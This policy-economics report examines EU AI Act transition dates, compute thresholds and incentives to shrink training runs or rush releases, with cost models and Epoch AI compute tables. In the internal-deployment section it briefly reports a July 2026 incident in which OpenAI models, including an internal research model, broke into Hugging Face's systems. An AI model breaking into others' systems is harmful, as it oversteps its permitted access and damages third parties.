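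A provider that first released a model in the EU on 1 August 2025 has two years to comply, but if it had released the model a day later, it would have had to comply at once. No other date in the sequence separates old models from new ones in this way.

The two extra years may let some providers avoid the duties entirely. If a provider released a model in July 2025 and withdraws it after 18 months, around January 2027, it never has to meet the duties for that model. A provider that keeps an older model on the market also gets some lasting relief, because the Commission does not expect it to retrain the model to undo past actions where that is impossible, or to recover information about training data where that would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify these gaps.

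*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, published by the law firm Simmons & Simmons before the 2 August 2025 deadline, discussed placing both original and modified models on the market before that date as a partial remedy for uncertainty about the rules. Developers could therefore have known the advantage of an early release, though this doesn't show that any of them acted on it.

A company gained less from releasing a model before August 2025 if it planned to release another one later. It had to prepare for the duties anyway, and one copyright policy can cover all its models. The early release mainly saved it the work specific to that model, such as the documentation, the training summary and, for a model with systemic risk, the evaluations and risk assessment.

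The 2026 date, by contrast, did not change a developer's duties. Whether a developer released its model in June or September 2026, the Commission could fine it for a breach from 2 August. The Commission said it would enforce against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". Developers therefore needed to finish their compliance work, and releasing a model earlier would not have helped. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a provider for a breach it had already corrected by 2 August.

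The duties were nonetheless binding in the first year. From 2 August 2025, the Commission could designate models as having systemic risk. Providers that had trained, were training or were planning a systemic-risk model for later release had to notify the Commission by 16 August. The Commission promised to help companies that expected difficulties and to give particular consideration to those that had never placed such a model on the market.

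The 2027 date gives providers a reason to withdraw older models whose remaining sales do not justify the compliance work, but no reason to release new models sooner.

### When an upgraded model is still the same model

Developers keep changing their models after release, so how much the 2027 date helps them depends on whether an upgraded version counts as the old model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider, before or after release. The guidelines say the 2027 date covers older models throughout this lifecycle.

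Suppose a company began pre-training a model in February 2025, used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and first offered it to EU customers in July 2025. The company then released an upgraded version in March 2026. The table shows the compliance date under the Commission's guidelines for this case and some variations on it.

| What happened | Compliance date |
|---|---|
| The company released the original model in the EU in July 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
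| The company made the upgrade by training the same model further | 2 August 2027 |
| The company made the upgrade with a new large pre-training run | March 2026, on release |
| An independent company made the upgrade, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP | March 2026, for that company |
| The first EU release slipped from July to 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 |

The February start does not affect any of these dates, because Article 111(3) depends on when the provider placed the model on the market. If the release had been delayed to August, the company would have lost the two extra years to comply, even though it had finished nearly all the work before the rules applied. It would also have had to notify the Commission by 16 August.

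In the fourth row, the modification used 40% of the original compute, above the one-third limit for other companies. According to Clifford Chance, earlier working documents applied that limit to the original provider too. Under that rule, a company that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to upgrade its own model would have had a new model in March 2026. The final guidelines dropped the limit for original providers on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the cutoff. This made an early release more valuable, but a developer that had not followed the drafts closely would have had little time to respond.

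The law firms interpret the result with different degrees of confidence. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) concludes that the original provider's later work is "never a new model". Clifford Chance says the guidelines support an argument for keeping the 2027 date, and advises companies to read all the relevant documents together.

The more cautious reading seems better. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union, not the Commission, can interpret the Act authoritatively. A recital in the Act's introductory text, which courts use to interpret the Act, says general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Commission applies this mainly to companies other than the original developer, but the sentence has no such limit. If the 2026 version were far more capable than the 2025 one, a court might treat it as a new model with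 no transition period.

The guidelines also give no figure for when further training becomes a new "large pre-training run". They define such a run as foundational training on a large amount of data, which fine-tuning and other post-training may follow. On a literal reading, a provider could use more compute for reinforcement learning than it had used for pre-training and still have the same model. Such heavy use of reinforcement learning is more plausible than it once was, because developers have been scaling it up quickly. Training an existing model on trillions of new tokens is harder to classify.

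An upgrade may also take an older model over the systemic-risk threshold. If the July 2025 model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the upgrade added 2 × 10^24, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 in March 2026. Article 111(3) seems to postpone every duty in the Act, including notification, until August 2027. But crossing the threshold normally starts the two-week notification period, and it is unclear which rule would apply.

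If the July release had been only in the United States, it would not have secured the 2027 date. But if an American customer had built the model into a product and launched it in the EU that month, the Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market at that point. It would normally regard the original developer as the provider, unless the developer had clearly excluded use in the EU.

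### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves before they release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. He also cites a May 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A developer might also never release a model. If the Act did not cover internal models, a developer could use its most capable one indefinitely without being bound by any of the duties.

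In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume this. She starts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

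Under recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, by the law firm Weil, sums up the position on internal use as "Generally, no", subject to the same conditions.

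Those conditions could cover much of what AI companies do. A developer may train a large teacher model, keep it in-house and sell only smaller models trained on its outputs. The teacher is arguably essential for providing those products. The same might be true of an internal model that writes much of the code for a commercial one. Neither the recital nor the guidelines explains how close the connection between the internal model and the product must be.

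Pistillo considers the general question open but gives a broader argument for applying the Act. Companies usually build an internal model into an AI system, for example a coding agent with access to the company's computers. Under Recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. If putting a system into service includes using it in-house, the Act would cover most internal use of advanced models.

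There are good objections to this. Article 2 applies the Act to providers "putting into service" AI systems, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments left that wording unchanged. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 says the duties should "in any case" not apply to purely internal processes that meet its conditions, which suggests this exemption overrides the sentence about integrated models.

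The Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same argument as Pistillo but accepts this exception. The exemption's scope depends largely on whether using AI to develop better commercial AI counts as scientific research, and whether a model that is also used for other work in the company can have research as its sole purpose.

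Whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market would affect when duties apply as well as which models are covered. Suppose a developer's European staff used a model in July 2025 and the developer began selling it to customers in September. If the internal use counted, the developer could claim the 2027 date. Counting internal use would therefore bring more models under the Act, but it might also give some developers two more years to comply. California's law largely avoids this problem because it covers developers from when they start training.

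### High-risk AI systems

The transition rule for high-risk AI systems creates a different incentive. A system is a product that combines one or more models with other software, and the Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists product-safety laws, including those for medical devices.

Article 111(2) originally exempted high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their designs changed significantly from that date (original text reproduced in *Article 111, EU AI Act*). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced this fixed date with the date on which the high-risk requirements begin to apply. It also postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those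 under Annex I.

The cutoff for the exemption has therefore moved by 16 months for the first group and two years for the second. Unlike the transition period for general-purpose models, the exemption has no end date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor that launches recruitment software for private employers in November 2027 could sell it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, but if it launched in January 2028, it would have to meet them all from the start.

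According to the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold or put into service even one unit before the cutoff can keep selling identical units afterwards without further certification. This fits physical products best. Software changes so often that the exemption may depend mainly on how regulators treat updates.

Under recital 177 of the Act, a significant design change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check a high-risk system must pass before sale) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older systems, because many will never have had such an assessment. The new regulation adds some uncertainty, because the same recital states both that the exemption lasts as long as the design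 "remains unchanged" and that a significant change ends it.

Fixing a fault in the recruitment software would probably not be a significant change, but adapting it to decide promotions probably would be. Replacing the language model inside it is harder to judge, because the software might do the same job for the same customers but make different errors and treat groups of applicants differently. A vendor that wants to keep the exemption may put off replacing the model, even if the new one would be safer. A provider of an older general-purpose model does not have this reason to wait, because the Commission's guidelines let it upgrade the model and keep the 2027 deadline.

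The amending regulation also created a small incentive to release some generative systems before 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while providers of newer systems had no extra time. This four-month extension applied only to the marking duty for AI systems, and the amendments did not change Article 111(3).

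### The campaign for delay

Companies also tried to have the 2025 date postponed. In late June 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, called for a pause in applying the Act. In an open letter in early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Simmons & Simmons reported that member states and EU institutions were also discussing a postponement for general-purpose models. The Commission refused and confirmed the timetable, with no grace period or pause, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

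Developers have less reason to rush a release if they expect a postponement. Suppose a developer plans to launch in September 2025 but could launch in July for an extra €10 million. The earlier launch would give it two more years to comply, which it values at €15 million. If the August date is certain, the developer gains €5 million by rushing. If it sees a 40% chance of a long postponement, the expected benefit of rushing falls to €9 million, less than the cost, because a postponement would give it the extra time anyway. With these figures, the developer should wait whenever it thinks the chance of postponement is above one in three. The calculation assumes that legislators would move the cutoff for older models along with the compliance date, as they later did for high-risk systems.

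When the Commission refused in July 2025 to delay the rules, developers again had more reason to rush, but only about four weeks remained. That was enough time to bring forward the release of a nearly finished model, but not to complete a large training run scheduled for the autumn.

The campaign succeeded for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, when many already considered the August 2026 date unrealistic, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament and the Council rejected its plan to make the new dates conditional. Both supported the fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028 before they had agreed on a final text, according to an earlier A&O Shearman briefing. The three institutions reached a deal on 6 May 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White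 & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Vendors of high-risk systems therefore had good reason from late 2025 to expect more time, although they could not be certain until the last week of July 2026. If few of them rushed products out before August 2026, that would be weak evidence of how they respond to a deadline they expect to hold. The new dates may be a better test, but vendors might expect another postponement. Legislators justified the first postponement by citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, and vendors can watch whether the same delays recur before December 2027.

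## When a developer gains by staying under a threshold or beating a date

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold draws a sharp line between one company and the next. Economists call such a line a notch, meaning a point where a small increase in some quantity causes a jump in cost. Most of their work on notches concerns taxes, but the same reasoning applies to compute thresholds and, with some changes, to dates.

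### Bunching below, a gap above

*Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives an American example. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim a 50% tax credit on up to $2,000 of retirement savings. If the couple earned one dollar more, the rate fell to 20%, which could cost them up to $600. A couple earning $30,300 could therefore have had more money and more free time by earning $300 less.

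In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) call the incomes for which this is true the region of strictly dominated choice. No one who understands the rule and can adjust should stay there. People who would have earned somewhat more also cut back, because what they gain by earning above the threshold isn't worth the extra work. At a higher income still, the person economists call the marginal buncher is indifferent between dropping to the threshold and staying above it. Everyone whose original income was between the threshold and that person's moves down to the threshold, which produces bunching there and a gap above it.

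The number of extra cases at the threshold gives an estimate of how far people moved:

extra cases ≈ (cases per unit of income that the threshold would have had anyway) × (width of the range from which people moved)

In practice the gap is never empty. Some people care more than others about the extra income, and some don't notice the notch or can't adjust. In the Pakistani tax records that Kleven and Waseem studied, about 90% of wage earners in the dominated regions stayed there. Kleven and Waseem use these people to measure such obstacles, called frictions, and to estimate how much bunching there would be without them. AI developers are few and have lawyers, so they are less likely than wage earners to overlook a rule. But they plan training around whole clusters of chips and fixed schedules, and may find it awkward to adjust a run slightly.

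A notch can also make people give up the activity, which for a developer could mean keeping a model out of the EU. Kleven and Waseem show that this rarely happens just above the threshold, where people lose almost nothing by moving below it, and becomes more likely further above it.

### A simple model of a training run

The following model is illustrative, and its values are assumptions rather than estimates from any developer's accounts. A developer chooses training compute C. Its benefit is a·ln C, so every doubling of compute is worth the same amount to it. Its cost is p·C, where p is the price of one FLOP. Net benefit is highest where the last FLOP earns exactly what it costs:

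a/C = p, so the preferred compute is C* = a/p

If C* is above the threshold T, the developer can train the model it wants and pay a compliance cost K, or cut the run to T. Cutting loses a·ln(C*/T) in benefit and saves p(C* − T) in training costs. Since a = p·C*, the net loss is:

p[C*·ln(C*/T) − (C* − T)]

The developer cuts when K is greater than this loss. With 10^25 FLOP priced at $14 million, the losses at the European systemic-risk threshold are:

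| Planned compute (FLOP) | Benefit given up | Training cost saved | Net loss from cutting to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | $1.47 million | $1.40 million | $0.07 million |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | $8.5 million | $7.0 million | $1.5 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | $19.4 million | $14 million | $5.4 million |
| 5 × 10^25 | $113 million | $56 million | $57 million |
| 10^26 | $322 million | $126 million | $196 million |

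A small cut loses the developer little because the last part of the run was barely worth paying for. The loss grows roughly with the square of the cut. A developer planning to use 10% more compute than the threshold would give up about $70,000, less than the cost of one employee for a year. At ten times the threshold, the loss would be nearly $200 million.

The $14 million estimate assumes the developer uses Nvidia's H100, the chip used to train many of the large models of 2023 and 2024. Its rated speed is about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. Nvidia's later B200 is about 2.3 times as fast. At an assumed $4 an hour, the same run costs about $12 million, or about $6 million if the developer trains at 8-bit precision and still gets 40% of the higher rated speed.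 These figures are rough because rental prices change a lot.

Published estimates fall on both sides of $14 million. The European Commission, citing a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, says a run at 10^25 FLOP costs "tens of millions of Euros". *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of a run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the high tens of millions of dollars, which implies less than $10 million for a run at 10^25 FLOP.

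The logarithm affects the result more than the price does. If customers mostly want the best model available, a developer that falls slightly behind may lose most of its sales, so reducing compute costs it more than the table shows. If the developer can make up for a smaller run with methods that add little to its counted compute, the reduction costs it less. Slemrod describes a similar response to vehicle taxes. After Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. The European rules limit such substitution for AI models because they count the compute used for most post-training and private synthetic data.

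### Estimates of compliance cost

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy organisation. For a model at 10^25 FLOP, it puts the cost at about €1 million, or 0.42% of a €234 million investment. Roughly half would pay for five extra staff to evaluate the model for four months. External evaluators would cost about €138,000, and technical documentation and a quality management system would together cost €360,000. The total rises slowly with compute, to about €1.4 million at 10^26 FLOP.

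The Future Society produced this estimate during the negotiations over the Act, to argue for stricter duties than those proposed. It assumed San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation, both of which raise the figure. But the estimate is based on a European Parliament draft rather than the final Act, and it has no separate item for incident reporting or cybersecurity, both of which the final Act requires. Protecting a model against well-resourced thieves could easily cost more than everything else in the estimate, although a developer with a valuable model would pay for much of that protection anyway.

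AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* suggests that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year, or about $0.2 million to $0.6 million at an assumed $200 an hour. The author, at a think tank sceptical of such laws, got the range by asking language models to read the Act, which is a weak method. An earlier post in the same project, AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, calls compliance-cost estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". For one Californian privacy rule, the language models' first-year estimates ranged from 90 to 580 hours, while the official figure was 120.

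The Future Society concludes that compliance costs are negligible compared with the cost of building a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing advanced AI, likewise expects them to be a small fraction of development costs. This suggests that developers can afford to comply, but they may still prefer to train a smaller model, because a compliance cost of 0.4% can exceed the loss from a small cut in model size.

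The next table gives the largest planned run, as a multiple of the 10^25 threshold, for which cutting would pay.

| Cost of crossing the threshold | If 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million | If it costs $14 million | If it costs $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| $5 million | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| $20 million | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| $100 million | 10.1 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

If staying under the threshold saves a developer about $1 million, as The Future Society estimates, only developers planning to use between 1 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP have a reason to cut their compute. Even if the saving is five times that, the range ends at about twice the threshold.

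This table uses rental prices for compute. The Future Society's €234 million includes about €192 million for buying chips and other hardware. If a developer had to buy all of it for one run, a smaller run would save much more money, but the developer would plan the larger run only if it were worth much more. The range would then end at about 1.1 times the threshold. Rental is the better measure for most developers, since they can reuse the chips.

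The American threshold gives developers much less reason to cut compute. At $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, a run at 10^26 costs $140 million, so even a $1 million compliance cost would justify cutting only runs up to about 12% above the threshold. New York's law also adds little for a developer that California's already covers.

The full cost of compliance falls only on a developer crossing the threshold for the first time, which narrows the group that gains by staying under it. Much of the compliance work applies to the company as a whole rather than to each model. A developer with a model over the threshold already has its risk framework, staff and procedures in place, and pays only to evaluate and document the next one.

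Such a developer usually won't stay near the threshold for long. If its preferred compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated for the largest runs, that compute rises from 1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in about three months. Shrinking one run then mostly postpones the company-wide costs until the next run. A developer whose budget grows slowly, or whose customers want models of roughly this size, has a more lasting reason to stay below the threshold. The most likely candidates are therefore second-tier developers with no model over the threshold yet.

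### Disclosure, liability and delay

Some burdens of crossing a threshold don't appear in a compliance budget and haven't been measured well. In the model, a developer planning 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cut its compute to the threshold only if it put the combined burden at more than $57 million. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold, the burden would have to exceed about $2 billion.

Delay could be the largest of these costs. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission but not to wait for approval, and a developer can evaluate a model while finishing the product. If compliance still delays a launch by two weeks, and each week of sales is worth $5 million, the cost of crossing the threshold rises from $1 million to $11 million. The range of runs worth cutting then extends to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But a developer whose model earns that much a week is probably planning a run far above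 that range, which would still not be worth cutting.

Liability also grows with the size of the company. For a provider with €20 billion in turnover, a 1% chance of the maximum European fine is an expected cost of €6 million. Staying under the threshold avoids only part of that cost, because the same maximum applies to breaches of the ordinary duties. A provider just under the threshold also risks a breach if it has miscounted its compute and never notified. In the United States, even if a developer were certain to face a $3 million penalty, New York's maximum for a repeat violation, avoiding it would justify cutting a training run to below the threshold only if the planned run were no larger than about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

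The cost of disclosure is harder to estimate. A developer may fear that publishing its risk assessments will help competitors or people suing it, or embarrass it if the results are poor. Yet some business customers prefer a supplier that can show its evaluations, and several large developers published them before any law required it. For a company that is strongly committed to secrecy, or whose model performs badly on safety tests, disclosure might cost tens of millions of dollars. That cost is the most plausible reason for a developer at three or four times the threshold to cut its training compute to get under it.

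The Commission may designate a model below the threshold, which slightly weakens the incentive to stay under it. If this possibility lowers the expected saving from $1 million to $0.8 million, the largest run worth cutting falls from 1.4 × 10^25 to about 1.36 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Releasing before a date

Slemrod calls the equivalent for dates a time notch. A developer that would otherwise release a model after the compliance date gains by releasing it earlier if

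V > L + W

where V is the value of the duties it avoids or postpones, L is the cost of losing some testing, and W is the cost of selling a less finished product. L includes the greater chance of an embarrassing or harmful failure, but only the part of the harm that falls on the developer. An early release can therefore pay for the company even when it is a bad bargain for everyone else.

As with compute, if the planned release date was about right commercially, a developer loses almost nothing by releasing a day or two earlier. The loss then grows faster and faster as the developer gives up work that matters. Slemrod reports that, in response to taxes, people generally change the timing of transactions more readily than how they account for them, and change real activity such as work and saving least of all. He explains that the taxed event is often only loosely tied to what people care about.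 An investor can sell shares in December instead of January and still spend the money whenever she likes. A release date is somewhat similar, because a developer cares about sales over the model's whole life.

The AI Act's two-year transition period is worth much less to a developer that will soon release another model. Suppose that, to comply, a company would have to spend:

- $0.4 million to set up company-wide procedures
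- $0.6 million to evaluate and document its model
- $50,000 a month to keep the procedures running

If the company releases the model on 1 August 2025 and releases no other model before withdrawing it two years later, it saves the whole $2.2 million. If it releases a successor after six months, the successor must comply from its first day, so the company has to set up the procedures and start paying the monthly costs in February 2026. It then saves $0.9 million ($0.6 million on the first model and $0.3 million in running costs for six months), plus a little interest on the set-up money.

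If advancing a release costs $2,000 times the square of the number of days, ten days would cost $200,000 and thirty days $1.8 million. The company without a successor would advance its release by up to 33 days, and the company with one by up to 21. These costs are guesses, but any developer that replaces its models quickly should advance a release by days or weeks. A developer that upgrades the same model instead would save more, if the Commission is right that later versions keep the 2027 date.

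Developers gain even less by beating the date in New York's law. A developer that releases a model in December 2026 instead of January 2027 avoids one transparency report, but it must still publish the Californian report, which New York's mirrors, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

It is much harder to bring forward a training run than a release. A developer with a finished model can release it sooner by shortening the last round of testing or launching with fewer features. A developer that wants to finish training earlier needs chips, data and staff sooner. It must usually take them from other projects, which requires many months' notice.

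The developer would also get a worse model. If its available compute grows fourfold a year, a run that starts three months early has about 29% less compute. For a run planned at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the net loss under the earlier cost model is about $1.5 million, not counting any disruption to other projects. That already exceeds the $0.9 million saved in the example.

### The green paradox

Environmental economists have studied a related effect of rules announced in advance. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn used the term "green paradox" for the possibility that plans to limit fossil fuels later will speed up their extraction now. The owner of an oil field has a fixed stock and can sell a barrel today or keep it. If a barrel earns $50 today and $55 next year, and the interest rate is 10%, selling now and waiting are worth the same. If the government announces a tax of $10 a barrel from next year,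 waiting yields only $45, so the owner pumps more now. As other owners do the same, today's price falls and people burn more oil, at least for a while.

The comparison with AI holds in one respect, since developers can also respond to a rule's announcement and can change more when they have more notice. This is the main reason to look for changes in training plans as well as release dates.

The comparison with oil fails in other respects. An oil owner is deciding when to use up a limited stock, but a developer that releases one model can still release the next. The developer also already has a reason to use its chips fully, because chip time left idle this month is lost. Oil burned before the tax escapes it for good, while a model released before August 2025 becomes subject to the duties in 2027 if it is still on sale. Waiting also usually makes a model better or cheaper, since chips and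 algorithms improve, whereas a barrel of oil stays the same.

The paradox would better fit a law that forbade training above some size but left existing models alone, because developers who expected it would have good reason to train the largest model they could before it took effect. The current European and American laws impose duties on developers of large models but don't limit how many they may train. The European exemption for older high-risk systems is closer to the oil case, because for most products it has no end date.

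### Patterns to look for

Each response would leave a different trace in data on models and release dates.

| Response | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Developers train smaller models | Too many models just below 10^25 FLOP and too few from there to about 1.4 × 10^25, or 2.5 × 10^25 if other costs are high; no change far above |
| Developers arrange the work so that less compute counts | The same excess below the threshold, but with models more capable than their counted compute suggests |
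| Developers keep models out of the EU | Models above the threshold missing or late in the EU but on sale elsewhere |
| Developers advance releases | Too many releases in the two or three weeks before 2 August 2025 and too few in the weeks after; no such pattern around 2 August 2026, when no duties changed |
| Developers advance training | Large runs that start earlier and end smaller, beginning months before the date |
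| Developers respond as in the green paradox | More large runs overall from the time the rule becomes likely |

The excess of models below the threshold would probably be spread out, not piled up at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training adds to the European count, so a careful developer would leave room for it, and compute estimates have a margin of error. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of blurred response. It allows for choices that come in lumps, and produces a region above the notch that is thinner than usual but not empty.

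The small number of models is a bigger obstacle. If developers would otherwise train 20 models for every tenfold range of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, only about three would fall between 1 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If half of those developers responded to the threshold, one or two models would be missing. Kleven and Waseem had tax records for every filer in Pakistan, and they considered such records essential because errors in survey data often hide bunching. An outside estimate of an AI model's compute that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 is enough to move the model across the entire gap.

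Any excess is also hard to interpret. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, argue that one can't infer how strongly people respond to a threshold from the size of a bunch without assumptions about where they would have been otherwise. Models might group just under 10^25 FLOP, for example, because many developers use clusters of a similar size. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, adds that the usual methods can mislead when one period's choice depends on the last, and finds that they overestimated bunching among charities. The same problem arises with successive models from one developer, which often reuses a design, a dataset and a cluster, so five of its models just below the threshold may reflect a single decision.

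## Training compute of released models around the thresholds

If developers were limiting training compute to avoid the EU's extra duties, there should be few models just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The best public data, from Epoch AI, show no such shortage. But the data stop before the duties began, and many of the estimates are too rough to tell which side of the threshold a model is on.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

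Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP among large developers' recent releases, the top models on benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. It lists 33 models that it believes reached the threshold. It names another 22 that it believes did not, but can't confidently rule out. In late November 2026, the newest models on the list still dated from mid-2025.

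When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch uses that figure. Otherwise it uses one of three methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes.

The first method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six operations. For Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, this gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch prefers this method because it needs the fewest assumptions.

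The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, which is typically 30% to 50%. According to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Training for 95 days at a third of the rated speed gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch's figure. The assumption about speed matters more near a threshold. For 10,000 H100 chips running for 30 days, the estimate is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% of the rated speed and 1.3 × 10^25 at 50%.

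Epoch uses the third method when a developer publishes almost nothing. It fits a curve relating training compute to scores on a benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that would match the unknown model's score. It repeats this for several benchmarks and takes the median. It does not do this for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because using more compute on each answer also raises their scores.

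Epoch labels its estimates for nine of the 33 models high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure. Epoch included OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, because users preferred its output to that of a Meta model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more computing power.

Epoch also counts compute differently from the AI Act. Its database records fine-tuning compute separately from the main total, while the European rules include it, along with the compute used to generate most private synthetic data. A model that Epoch puts slightly below 10^25 FLOP may therefore be above the legal threshold.

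### No gap above 10^25

The table sorts the 25 models with a compute figure into bands, each about 1.4 times as wide as the one before. It separates models announced before EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 from later ones. The first band is the range in which a developer would gain by shrinking its training run to stay below the threshold, if crossing it cost about $1 million.

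| Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Announced before the agreement | Announced after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.4 × 10^25 | 1 | 5 |
| 1.4–2.0 × 10^25 | 0 | 3 |
| 2.0–2.8 × 10^25 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.8–4.0 × 10^25 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.0–5.7 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 |
| 5.7–8.0 × 10^25 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 8.0 × 10^25 | 0 | 2 |

After the agreement, the first band has five models, while the next three average 3.7. Suppose the first band would also have had 3.7 without the rule, but half of those developers cut their training runs to avoid it. The expected number would then be 1.8, and the chance of seeing five or more would be about 4%. Taken at face value, this is fairly good evidence against a large response.

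This result depends on very few models, though. Two of the five, Inflection-2.5 and Mistral Large, might be below the threshold. Without them, the band has three models, and the chance of seeing at least three rises to 28%. GLM-4 and Mistral Large also came out within three months of the agreement, so their developers probably planned the training runs before it.

A full bunching test would also count models just below the threshold. The 22 models that Epoch can't rule out can't be used for that count, because they include models whose compute Epoch could not estimate. Epoch was searching for models above 10^25 FLOP, and it chose which Chinese models to examine by whether they scored higher than models known to be just below that threshold. This search could easily miss a weaker model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

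Epoch's wider database covers smaller models, but it has gaps too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. If developers near the threshold are more or less likely than others to publish their compute, the missing data could create a false cluster or hide a real one.

The release dates are a bigger problem. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that released a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and planned to replace it within two years could expect never to have to meet the systemic-risk duties for it, so it had little reason to make the model smaller. The absence of a gap in these data would therefore be expected even if developers now respond strongly to the rule. Testing whether they do would require compute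 figures for models released since August 2025, which Epoch's list does not include.

### The models closest to the threshold

A few models used close to 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which may suggest either that their developers tried to stay below the threshold or that they did not mind crossing it.

| Model | Epoch's figure (FLOP) | Developer and date | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
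| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Meta, April 2024 | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Alibaba, September 2024 | About 73 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens |
| Movie Gen | Slightly under 10^25 | Meta, October 2024 | Reported training compute |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Inflection, November 2023 | Developer's announcement |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Inflection, March 2024 | Epoch's judgement |
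| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Mistral, February 2024 | Training cost and chip rental prices |
| Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Saudi Aramco, March 2024 | 250 billion parameters, 7 trillion tokens |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Huawei, April 2025 | 135 billion parameters, 13.2 trillion tokens |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Zhipu, January 2024 | Parameter and token counts |

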